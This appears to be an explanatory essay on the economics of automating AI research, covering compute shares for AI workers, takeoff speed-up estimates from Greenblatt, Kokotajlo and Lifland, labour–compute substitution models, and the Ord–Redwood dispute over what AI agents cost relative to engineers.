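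This figure is a share of the work, so it doesn't directly measure the speedup. If Claude did its 26% instantly and gave no help with anything else, the work would take 74% as long, which is a speedup of about 1.35 times. That is far below the four- to ninefold increase in labour that Cotra thinks a doubling of progress requires. If METR and Cotra are roughly right, much of the benefit must come from Claude's help with work that people still lead, or from research that people wouldn't otherwise have done.

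The 26% would also be the same whether Claude was cheap or expensive to run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how companies allocate compute, alongside how much research AI does and how well people oversee it. But press accounts disagree about one of the main results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research took about 12% of the company's research and development compute in the week of July 13–20. Implicator instead interpreted the 12% as safety work's share of the compute used for AI-driven research. On that reading, the figure doesn't show how much compute Claude uses as a researcher.

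Even if EconoTimes is right, the 12% figure isn't directly comparable with the AC's budget, which is 5% of all the company's compute. If research and development used half of Anthropic's compute, 12% of that would be 6% of the total. The 12% might include compute for experiments that Claude runs as well as for running Claude itself, in which case the share used for AI labour would be smaller.

EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents as a way to control the pace of development. Such a limit would directly restrict compute, which Anthropic's acceleration threshold doesn't measure.

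### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an internal goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026, "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs", and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said OpenAI might completely fail to achieve the goal.

The number of GPUs describes how widely OpenAI hoped to use the intern, and doesn't limit how many GPUs each copy may use. On 200,000 GPUs, the invented lab could run 20,000 copies of System A or 200 of System B. Either could fit the description, although A would provide a hundred times as much labour. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. By that estimate, 200,000 H100s would have been about 18% of the company's compute, more than three times the share that the AC definition allows, although OpenAI planned to have more chips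 by the time the intern arrived.

The announcement also gave no test of skill or acceleration that a system must pass to count as an "intern". OpenAI could count a system that completes small research tasks by itself, or require one that makes its researchers measurably faster. A system could pass the first test while costing far more than a human intern, but to pass the second it would have to be cheap enough for many researchers to use, or good enough that a few copies measurably sped up their work.

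## Why copies, speed and compute share matter for takeoff

Forecasts of a fast takeoff depend on how much automated researchers are expected to speed up AI progress. The speed-up depends on their skill, but also on how many of them a company can run, how fast they work and how much compute they leave for experiments. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) estimates the speed-up by comparing three imaginary companies. The guesses in the essay are Greenblatt's.

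| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company that has hired rapidly | Like the 100 best in the world |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

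NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. SlowCorp has only a week to do its research, with a fifth of NormalCorp's staff and nobody better than the median researcher. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose researchers are AIs, each as good as the best people in the field and 50 times as fast. They do 50 years' work in one calendar year, so the table lists their compute as 200,000 chips for 50 years instead of 10 million chips for one year.

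Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a similar improvement in labour, so it should speed up progress by a similar amount, at least tenfold. Greenblatt's best guess is about 20-fold. A much lower estimate would require an explanation of why slowing researchers down hurts progress so much more than speeding them up helps it.

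Staff numbers grow fivefold in the first step and 50-fold in the second. Greenblatt made the second increase larger to allow for diminishing returns to extra people. Raising 5 to the power 0.7 and 50 to the power 0.3 each gives about 3, so the two steps increase useful labour by roughly the same factor.

The scenario also assumes that AI researchers need very little compute. Each one runs at 50 times human speed on about 10 H100s, so all 200,000 use a fifth of the company's chips. That is a fifth of an H100 per human-speed copy, whereas the invented laboratory's System A needs 10 GPUs per copy. If those GPUs were H100s, an equivalent workforce of System A copies would need 100 million of them, ten times as many as the company has. A fifth of the company's chips could run only 2,000 copies of System B at human speed, half the number of workers NormalCorp already employs.

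Greenblatt accepts that the first AI researchers might be fewer and slower, and suggests reading the scenario as a description of what happens after costs have had time to fall. The 20-fold speed-up is therefore a guess about AI researchers that are cheap to run, rather than about the first ones with the necessary skill.

### Taking away the speed or the copies

The effects of speed and copies can be separated if progress rises with the square root of labour, as in Cotra's calculation. Under Greenblatt's discount, having 50 times as many researchers is worth as much as making the same researchers 3.2 times as fast. Combined with the 50-fold speedup, this multiplies labour by 162 and progress by 12.7. The higher quality of the AI researchers must then account for the remaining factor of about 1.6.

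Kokotajlo and Lifland break down their own 2025 estimate for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in a similar way. Making every researcher 30 times as fast speeds up progress sevenfold. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by 3, and making them all as good as the best one multiplies it by another 2.5. They then roughly halve the result, to a 26-fold speedup, because the AIs would mostly be copies of each other and share the same blind spots.

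| What the AI researchers have, besides skill | Speed-up, from Greenblatt's 20 | Speed-up, from Kokotajlo and Lifland's 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and copies | 20 | 26 |
| Speed only | 11 | 9 |
| Copies only | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Neither | 1.6 | 1.2 |

On the first estimate, 200,000 world-class researchers working at human speed would make progress a little under three times as fast. Without the copies, 4,000 of them working at 50 times human speed would make progress 11 times as fast.

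The second estimate probably underestimates how much copies would add without the speedup. Kokotajlo and Lifland judged what extra workers would add to a staff that was already working 30 times as fast and was therefore short of compute. Slower workers would have more compute for each hour of work, so they could make better use of extra colleagues. Lifland contributed to both estimates, so the agreement between the estimates isn't strong evidence.

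The factor of 7 for speed is based on little data. Researchers who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth as much compute per hour of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that this would cut what they achieve per hour to 22% of normal, and 30 times 22% is about 7. They extrapolated the 22% from a guess that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work at 40% of their usual pace. The median answer in their poll of six AI safety researchers was 60%, which they lowered to 40% because they thought research at leading companies needed more compute. With 60%, the factor would be about 14.

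### Labour and experiments in one formula

The square root used above comes from a standard economic model, the Cobb–Douglas function:

Research output = labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

The exponent a measures how much labour matters. If a is 1/2 and compute stays fixed, 100 times as much labour gives 10 times the output, and 10,000 times gives 100 times the output. A company can increase its output without limit by adding workers.

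Many people doubt this, because researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines that objection using a more general formula:

Research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × experiment compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Labour, compute and output all start at 1. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes a Cobb–Douglas function with a = 1/2. When ρ is negative, labour and compute are poor substitutes and output has a ceiling. As labour grows without limit, the labour term approaches zero and output approaches 2^(−1/ρ). For ρ = −0.4, a figure from a study of American manufacturing, the ceiling is 5.7.

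| Labour, compared with today | Output, Cobb–Douglas | Output, ρ = −0.2 | Output, ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 times | 100 | 15 | 5.3 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 5.7 |

Suppose a company already has 100 times today's labour and its AI workers then become 100 times cheaper, so it can run 100 times as many. Its output rises tenfold in the Cobb–Douglas case, but by only 36% when ρ is −0.4. If labour and experiments are poor substitutes, whether a company can afford its first large AI workforce matters much more than how cheap that workforce later becomes.

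The same formulas can test Greenblatt's symmetry argument if we ignore differences in staff quality. With a Cobb–Douglas function, NormalCorp is about 12 times as productive as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp is about 13 times as productive as NormalCorp. With ρ at −0.4, the first ratio is 37 and the second is only 4. Someone can therefore believe that SlowCorp would be far less productive than NormalCorp and still expect only modest gains from automation. Greenblatt and Lifland mention this possibility and compare it to growing wheat, where a farm with a hundredth of its usual water would lose most of its crop but a hundred times the usual water would hardly help.

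Greenblatt replies that this requires today's balance of labour and compute to be special. Aliens who were 50 times slower than people and only as good as a median researcher could run the same thought experiment, with a company staffed by people as the hypothetical improvement. Unless independent evidence shows that the returns to labour diminish sharply at about the human level, people have no more reason than the aliens to expect sharply diminishing returns.

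### Can labour replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well compute and labor substitute for each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that period. If companies shift strongly towards the input that has become cheaper, the two are good substitutes. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution, which is 1 for a Cobb–Douglas function and lower for poor substitutes.

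Whitfill and Wu's first model uses total research compute and gives an elasticity of 2.58. At that level, a shortage of compute would not cap progress. Their second model assumes that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. It gives −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more of these large experiments.

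The data are too thin to decide between the models, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, so the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. This is a particular problem for the second model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-authored, calls the findings inconclusive. It suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

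*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses a Cobb–Douglas function with exponents of about 2/3 for compute and 1/3 for labour. A thousandfold increase in labour then speeds up research tenfold, compared with 32-fold if the exponents are equal. Ho and Whitfill find that with the lower labour exponent, software improvements would no longer generate enough extra research to keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

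Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, studies the bottleneck created by research tasks that AI can't yet do, and leaves out experiment compute. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, an unlimited number of AI workers who could do half of the tasks would raise research capacity only about sixfold. If they could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. Having many copies therefore helps much more once AI can do nearly all the tasks, so a superhuman coder (SC), which needs only to code, may gain less from copies than a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

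In Tadepalli's model, progress on a fixed stock of chips keeps accelerating only if AI learns to do new tasks fast enough and also gets cheaper to run fast enough. The acceleration continues in 49% of simulations. Running costs that fall too slowly are the more likely obstacle, because the decline in costs is the weaker of the two factors in 80% of simulations. Knowing how fast AI efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration happens, more than all the other inputs together.

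Davidson doubts that economists' usual estimates of ρ, which run from about −1.2 to −0.15, apply to AI research. Those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automation could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of having more workers, rather than smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whichever input has become plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI workers could reorganise in days or weeks.

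Davidson chooses a ρ between −0.2 and 0, mainly because lower values imply ceilings on the pace of progress that seem too low to him. He finds it implausible that even unlimited superintelligent labour would be limited to less than 10 times today's pace. His choice of ρ therefore rests mainly on an intuition about the result that ρ is used to calculate. He also argues that the choice within this range makes little difference until labour has grown by a factor of about 100,000, but the table above shows a threefold gap at 1,000 times today's labour, with outputs of 10 and 32. Allowing for compute bottlenecks, Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone would be equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

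### How much compute should go to AI workers?

Chips that run AI workers can't run experiments, so a company has to decide how to divide them. Suppose it has C chips, spends a share s of them on AI workers, and needs k chips for each human-speed copy. It then has sC/k workers and (1 − s)C chips for experiments. With a Cobb–Douglas function:

Research output = (sC/k)^a × ((1 − s)C)^(1 − a)

Only the factor s^a × (1 − s)^(1 − a) depends on how the company divides its chips. This factor is largest when a/s = (1 − a)/(1 − s), so the best share is s = a.

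The best division does not depend on k, the cost of a worker. If k halves, the company can get twice as many workers with the same share, which multiplies its output by 2^a whatever that share is. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general version of this result, in which a company that minimizes its costs spends on each input in proportion to how strongly output responds to it.

The result changes when the company also has human researchers. If AI and human labour simply add up, the best share becomes:

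s = a − (1 − a) × (compute share needed to match the human staff)

In the invented lab, System A would need 2% of the chips to match the staff and System B would need 200%. If a is 1/2 and both can do all of the research, the lab should give 49% of its compute to A and none to B, because the formula gives a negative share for B. Running B becomes worthwhile once a copy needs fewer than 500 GPUs. Since 500 GPUs cost $1,000 an hour, twice as much as an engineer, a lab that waited for cost parity would start running B too late.

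If AI workers and experiments are poor substitutes, the best share of compute for running workers falls as each worker needs less compute. The company soon has plenty of labour and gains more by using its chips for experiments. The table starts from a system for which the best share is half, and it leaves out human staff.

| Fall in the cost of AI workers | Best share, Cobb–Douglas | Best share, ρ = −0.4 | Best share, ρ = −1 |
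|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10-fold | 50% | 34% | 24% |
| 100-fold | 50% | 21% | 9% |
| 1,000-fold | 50% | 12% | 3% |
| 10,000-fold | 50% | 7% | 1% |

The effect reverses when the inputs are good substitutes. With Whitfill and Wu's higher elasticity of 2.58, a tenfold fall in cost would raise the best share from 50% to 97%.

These results make the 5% budget in the SC and automated coder (AC) definitions look odd as a prediction of company behaviour. In a Cobb–Douglas model, 5% is the best share only if labour's exponent is 0.05, and then a thousandfold increase in labour would speed up research by only 40%. Dean projects that at the end of 2027 AI workers will use 6% of all compute and experiments 35%, which gives AI workers about 15% of the compute that the two share. That share would be best with an exponent of about 0.15, and a thousandfold increase in labour would still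 speed up research less than threefold. Kokotajlo and Lifland's factor of 7 for working 30 times as fast implies an exponent of about 0.55, and a company that accepted that figure should devote about half of its research compute to AI workers.

A 5% share makes more sense if labour and experiments are poor substitutes and AI workers are already very cheap. With ρ at −0.4, their cost would have to fall about 30,000-fold from the table's starting point to justify that share. Research would then be close to its ceiling, and even cheaper workers would add little.

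The budget is easier to defend as a test. An AI that can replace the coders with 5% of the compute could do more with 30%, so a fixed budget sets a minimum that is comparable across companies. The 1% that the December 2025 SAR may use for research taste is also better justified than the 5% for coding. In the AI Futures Model, extra copies of a mediocre researcher don't improve a company's taste, so there is little reason to give them more compute.

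The share of compute that companies actually use to run AI can change quickly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. Cheaper AI can't explain all of the growth, because the models also became able to do more of the work, which raises the value of labour in the formula.

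### What forecasters expect from coders and researchers

Lifland and Jurkovic each estimated how much faster algorithms would improve with an SC than with no AI help. Jurkovic's median was 5.5 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 20, and Lifland's was 8.5 times, with an interval from 2.5 to 40. They assumed that algorithms accounted for half of AI progress in 2024 and growing compute for the other half. If compute kept growing at its old rate, overall AI progress would be about 3 times as fast under Jurkovic's median and about 5 times as fast under Lifland's.

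Kokotajlo and Lifland use a speed-up of 5 in their takeoff forecast. They expect the largest gain, a factor of 1.5 to 3, to come from giving most of the company's chips to its best project. Today those chips would stand idle while the team wrote its next experiment, but very fast coders would have it ready almost at once. Smaller experiments and less waste contribute a factor of 1.2 to 2 each, and more elaborate experiments add a little more. Most of these gains need speed or plentiful labour as well as skill, because an AI that coded as well as the best engineer but no faster would leave the chips idle for just as long.

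For the SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 25. Extending the method they used for the SC gave 417, which they rejected as too high. The breakdown described earlier gave 26. Their third method used the March 2024 interviews about 30 sped-up copies of each colleague. The answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace of AI progress and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average to convert it from overall progress to software progress, then multiplied by 2.5 because a SAR matches the best researcher, which gave 24.

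Other forecasters expected much less. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Cunningham and colleagues report that the experts gave a median chance of 20%, and the superforecasters 8%, that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. A little over a year later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had already roughly doubled in speed, but it measured progress with benchmarks rather than effective compute.

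### Why a speed-up belongs to its milestone

A speed-up of 25 applies to AI researchers that are 30 times as fast as people and 30 times as numerous, not to an AI that only just replaces the human staff.

Suppose that two AI systems can each do all of a company's research to the same standard as its people, using 5% of the company's compute. The first supplies 30 workers per human researcher, each 30 times as fast as a human. The second supplies one worker per human researcher, at human speed. Suppose also that the company keeps its human staff, and that progress rises with the square root of both labour and experiment compute. As in the AI Futures Model, quadrupling the number of workers adds as much labour as doubling their speed. The last column shows how long the company would take to do 19 years of human research, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate for getting from a SAR to a superintelligent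 AI researcher without AI help.

| AI workforce | Speed-up of research | Time to do 19 years of research |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per researcher, 30 times as fast, on 5% of compute | 12.5 | 18 months |
| One per researcher, at human speed, on 5% of compute | 1.16 | 16 years |
| The second system, on its best compute share (30%) | 1.36 | 14 years |

Both systems have the same skill and compute budget, but only the first produces anything like a fast takeoff. Giving the second system more of that budget helps only a little, because each extra worker adds less than the last and takes chips away from experiments. The discount on extra workers also lowers its best compute share to 30%, from 47.5% under the earlier formula, which has no such discount.

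The times assume a constant pace, which exaggerates the delay, because the company could run more and faster copies of the second system as running costs fell. The corrected 2025 forecast allowed about 9 to 22 months to go from one human-speed agent per engineer to the equivalent of an SC. A weak milestone may therefore come a year or two before the rapid progress that people associate with the strong one, and the wait could be longer if costs fall slowly.

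The November 2026 forecasts put the SAR in 2027 but don't require it to be 30 times as fast or as numerous as people. Someone who combines the 2027 date with the 2025 speed-up of 25 therefore assumes that the AI will meet conditions the newer definition leaves out.

Greenblatt's own takeoff claim also depends on strong conditions. If AI researchers like AutomatedCorp's sped up research more than 20-fold, Greenblatt finds it hard to see how the following year could bring less than three ordinary years of AI progress. The claim doesn't cover a company that can run only 2,000 copies of System B.

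### Objections to the thought experiment

Several readers challenged the comparison in the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. One pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s per researcher and couldn't finish an ordinary large training run in a week. The reader argued that companies have built their methods around today's ratio of staff to compute, so suddenly changing it would cause chaos. A fairer comparison would be a SlowCorp that had always had few people and vast numbers of chips. It would have automated its experiments long ago and would lose less from having slow staff. The reader said they had no intuition about how such a company would perform.

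Greenblatt and Lifland had partly anticipated this objection, pointing out that AI researchers in 2025 used over 10 million times as much compute as researchers did 12 years earlier, when the image-recognition system AlexNet was new, and that the field adapted. The reader answered that the field had not had to adapt all at once. As the reader conceded, the objection weakens the evidence from SlowCorp more than it limits AutomatedCorp, because AutomatedCorp's staff would have plenty of working time to reorganise.

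Other readers argued that some steps can't be hurried. A training run on ten times as many chips doesn't finish ten times sooner, because the chips have to exchange data. The engineer in the earlier example spends two hours of a ten-hour task waiting for a test run, so doing everything else instantly would make the task only five times as fast. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* takes its name from this kind of limit. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore such limits on the chips, which makes their scenario more favourable to automation than a real company would be. Still, researchers can stop hopeless runs early, replace long runs with shorter ones and work on other projects while they wait, so the time lost to waiting might shrink.

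One reader thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a 20-fold one, because a thousand groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt replied that even if extra workers add very little, the AIs are still fast. That reply doesn't apply to an AI that meets a definition only by running many copies.

The most serious dispute is over whether large experiments limit algorithmic progress. If only experiments near the scale of the biggest training runs are informative, better algorithms don't let a company run more of them, because the experiments and the biggest runs become more efficient by the same factor. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips. If these experiments were the limit, he argues, algorithmic progress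 should have slowed.

There is evidence that scale matters, though. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which reports interviews with AI researchers, describes some new algorithms that worked at large scale but not at small scale. A commenter on the slow-corporations essay doubted that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 (released in 2019) could have led researchers to reasoning models or tool use, because such models are too weak to learn those skills.

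Greenblatt suggested that a company could respond by designing its next model for a training run perhaps a thousand times smaller than its chips allow, which would leave enough compute for many experiments near that scale. He estimated that this would sacrifice the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress. AutomatedCorp, at 20 times the normal pace, would make that up in less than three months, while a company whose AI researchers only doubled its pace would need more than two years.

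## What AI agents cost compared with engineers: the dispute over METR's data

The hourly costs in earlier sections, $20 for System A and $2,000 for System B, were invented. The most detailed public evidence on what real agents cost comes from METR's time-horizon tests, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord concluded that the best agents were probably becoming more expensive per hour of human work replaced, and that some already cost about as much as an engineer. A reply published by Redwood Research on March 27, 2026 put the cost at about 3% of a person's, with no upward trend.

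### Ord's sweet spots and saturation points

METR's total spending on each model doesn't answer the question, because METR doesn't try to save money. It runs an agent until its performance stops improving, and sometimes continues long after that. Ord instead used a chart that METR had published with its results for GPT-5. The chart shows the 50% time horizon each model reaches at each level of spending per task, and Ord divides one by the other:

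Hourly cost = spending per task ÷ time horizon

If an agent reaches a two-hour horizon with a budget of $20 per task, its cost is $10 per hour of human work, however long the agent takes.

The engineers' line on the chart is nearly straight, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. Their hourly cost is at least $120. The agents' curves climb steeply and then flatten. Ord calls the point with the lowest hourly cost the sweet spot. Before it, spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by more than 10%. At Ord's "saturation point", spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord calls this cut-off somewhat arbitrary, but it is close to what METR measures in its headline results.

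The sweet spots ranged from $0.40 an hour, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 4, to $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3. Agents cost far more near their limits. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour, and o3's rose to $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, almost three times the price of an engineer. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, so its cost per task rose from about $10 to $240 for work less than three times as long.

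Ord also found that models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. If that trend continued, the first AI able to do an engineer's job would resemble System B, and forecasts based on time horizons would give the arrival date of an AI too expensive to use widely.

Ord called this moderate evidence and listed several problems with it. METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from the price of o1, an older, expensive model, so the true figures might be several times lower. The chart covered only a few models, and Ord hadn't plotted hourly cost against release date. Some curves jump at the end because the model didn't submit its answer until its budget had almost run out. Ord later told readers that the data justified raising the question but were not enough to answer it.

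### Longer tasks or more expensive workers

An agent's bill can rise because it does longer tasks or because it costs more relative to an engineer doing the same work. If an agent costs 3% as much as an engineer at $120 an hour, a task that takes the engineer one hour costs $3.60 and a ten-hour task costs $36, but the agent is equally competitive on both. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argues that only a rise in the cost ratio should cause concern, since a company can push the ratio up only until the AI costs as much as a person. Greenblatt suspected that most of the progress in 2025 came from agents doing longer tasks at a similar ratio, but illustrated the argument with invented data.

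Ord replied that the early part of the curves looked even better than Greenblatt had assumed, with the horizon growing perhaps as the fifth power of spending. But he pointed out that OpenAI's newer models weren't always cheaper than its older ones for the same horizon.

Greenblatt answered that METR's curves are a poor guide to performance on a small budget. METR gives an agent a large budget and then works out how it would have scored if stopped early. An agent working to a $100 budget might leave an essential part of the task until the end and have nothing to show at $10, though it might have finished if it had been working to a $10 budget. Ord accepted this objection, which weakens the sweet spots as well as the saturation points because both come from the same curves.

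Four days later, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord still said he wouldn't be surprised if higher spending on inference explained part of the growth in METR's horizons. He expected AI progress to slow noticeably from 2027 rather than in 2026. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responded to a related argument by Ord, pointing out that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

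### Costs task by task

Redwood Research calculated the cost ratio from individual runs. For each model, it used successful runs on tasks between about 0.8 and 1.3 times as long as the model's 50% horizon. It estimated each run's cost from the number of tokens, divided that by what a person would cost, and took the median. For the current frontier models, the median was roughly 3%. The ratio did not trend upward across successive models, even though their horizons had grown from minutes to hours.

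Other estimates from METR's data are similar. In 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that agents cost about a thirtieth as much as a person. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a researcher at METR, said that agents on METR's longer tasks were limited to about 8 million tokens, so they cost at most a tenth as much as a qualified person.

The reply also tested whether progress depended on rising costs. It defines an affordable time horizon as the longest task for which the following probability is at least 50%:

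P(success within the cap) = P(success) × P(cost is below the cap, given success)

Redwood Research set caps at a quarter, an eighth, a sixteenth and a thirty-second of the human cost. The horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months from 2024 onwards with each cap and also without a cap. At 80% reliability, it doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months.

A cost cap can still shorten the horizon without slowing its growth. The median successful run near a frontier model's horizon costs about 3% of the human cost, close to the strictest cap of 1/32 (3.1%). So if half the attempts at that length succeed, only about a quarter succeed within that cap, and the horizon under the cap must be shorter. But if a cap halves the horizon, the AI reaches any given task length only one doubling later, or about three months.

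### Why the two methods disagree

METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to an agent's successes and failures on tasks of all lengths, so a success on a four-hour task raises the estimate even when the horizon is only 1.6 hours. In the chart that Ord used, a run that hasn't finished within the spending limit counts as a failure, so the estimate falls if the limit is too low to pay for that success. An agent therefore reaches its full horizon only if the limit is high enough for the longest tasks it can do. Ord divides this limit by the horizon, which is shorter than those tasks.

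Suppose an agent costs $2 for every hour of human work, whatever the task. A four-hour task costs $8. If the agent needs its successes on four-hour tasks to reach a horizon of 1.6 hours, Ord's method gives:

$8 ÷ 1.6 hours = $5 an hour

That is two and a half times what any of the work cost.

The difference was larger for GPT-5. Its successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but reaching a horizon in that range required a limit of more than $10 a task. When the limit rose above $10, most of the further gain came from tasks that take people 4 to 16 hours. Across models, Redwood Research calculated that Ord's method overstated the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64. The mismatch in task length probably explains only part of this, because a spending limit also has to cover unusually expensive runs, not just the typical run that a median describes.

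The limit still matters to a company, because an agent that fails may use all of it. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds on half of its attempts, and each success costs $1.29 while each failure costs $10. With one failure for each success, a finished task costs $11.29. An engineer would charge $180 for a task of an hour and a half, so even on this pessimistic assumption GPT-5 costs about 6% as much as the engineer, provided that the company can tell which attempts worked.

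The reply therefore gives the better estimate of what a typical task costs, but Ord's figures are more relevant to a company that wants the longest time horizon a model can reach and is willing to pay for it.

### How reliable is the 3%?

The reply counts only successful runs, and agents probably succeed more often on cheap tasks. When Redwood Research included failures, the ratios rose for o1 and o3, whose failed runs are also expensive, but there was no upward trend across models. The ratios also stayed below one at the 80% horizon, where agents complete most of the tasks, although o1 was notably more expensive there. Counting only successful runs therefore makes the 3% figure more doubtful than the lack of a trend.

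Token prices add further uncertainty. METR's data give only the total number of tokens for each run, so Redwood Research used the simple average of the input and output prices. This can overstate the cost, because output tokens cost more and agents often read much more than they write. If input costs $3 per million tokens and output $15, the average price for an agent that reads nine tokens for every one it writes is $4.20 per million, but the method assumes $9. Discounts for text that the model has already processed would reduce the true cost further. Redwood Research checked its estimates against a few tasks with exact costs and found them reasonable. An error of a factor of two or three in either direction would leave the ratio between 1% and 9%.

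The human side of the comparison may be a bigger problem, because METR timed skilled contractors who were new to the code. When METR gave contractors a few real issues from one of its own projects, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. AI companies would mostly be replacing engineers who know the code well. If those engineers have the same advantage over contractors, an agent that costs 3% as much as a contractor would cost 15–54% as much as one of them. The true figure could differ a great deal, since METR compared so few issues.

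METR's tasks are also cleaner than ordinary work. A program scores the results, the instructions are clear, and a single mistake is rarely disastrous. METR's *Notes* include a study from March 2026 of code that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software problems. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. If the same were true of METR's tasks, a measured success rate of 50% would mean a real rate of about 25%.

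### The cost of checking the work

A company without an automatic test has to pay someone to find out whether the agent has succeeded. Cunningham (2026), in *Metrics of Agent Ability*, describes a measure called cost of pass, which divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. Adding human review, and measuring everything as a share of what a person would cost to do the task, gives:

Cost ratio = (running cost + review cost) ÷ success rate

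The figures in the table are based on a running cost of 3% and on the assumptions that failed attempts cost as much as successful ones and that someone reviews every attempt.

| Time spent checking each hour's worth of work | Cost ratio at 50% success | Cost ratio at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 4% |
| 15 minutes | 56% | 35% |
| 30 minutes | 106% | 66% |

At a 50% success rate, the agent becomes more expensive than a person once checking takes more than about 28 minutes for each hour's worth of work. At 15 minutes, the agent costs 56% as much as a person, and review accounts for almost 90% of the agent's cost. Free tokens would lower the 56% only to 50%.

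The formula also assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success as the last, but an agent may fail some tasks every time. If the company gives the agent one attempt, spends 15 minutes an hour checking its work and hands the failures to an engineer, the ratio at 50% success is 3% + 25% + 50% = 78%. The company then saves 22% of the engineer's cost.

### When experiments are part of the bill

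Research tasks often have no definite end, and most of the cost may be for experiments rather than tokens. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) tests agents on work of this kind. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Entrants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as a person given the same money. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

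METR first estimated what people's improvements cost. Two prolific contributors said six of their records, which together made training 9.8% faster, had taken about 140 hours. METR also had an AI model estimate how long every record took, and raised those estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. It settled on about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

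It then gave six models up to $10,000 each, and access to 32 GPUs, to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The two best models did better than either of them.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, after rechecking | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Share of it that the contest's maintainer would probably accept | 60% | 50% |
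| Expenditure horizon, if people need $2,500 per 1% | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| If people need $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| If people need $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

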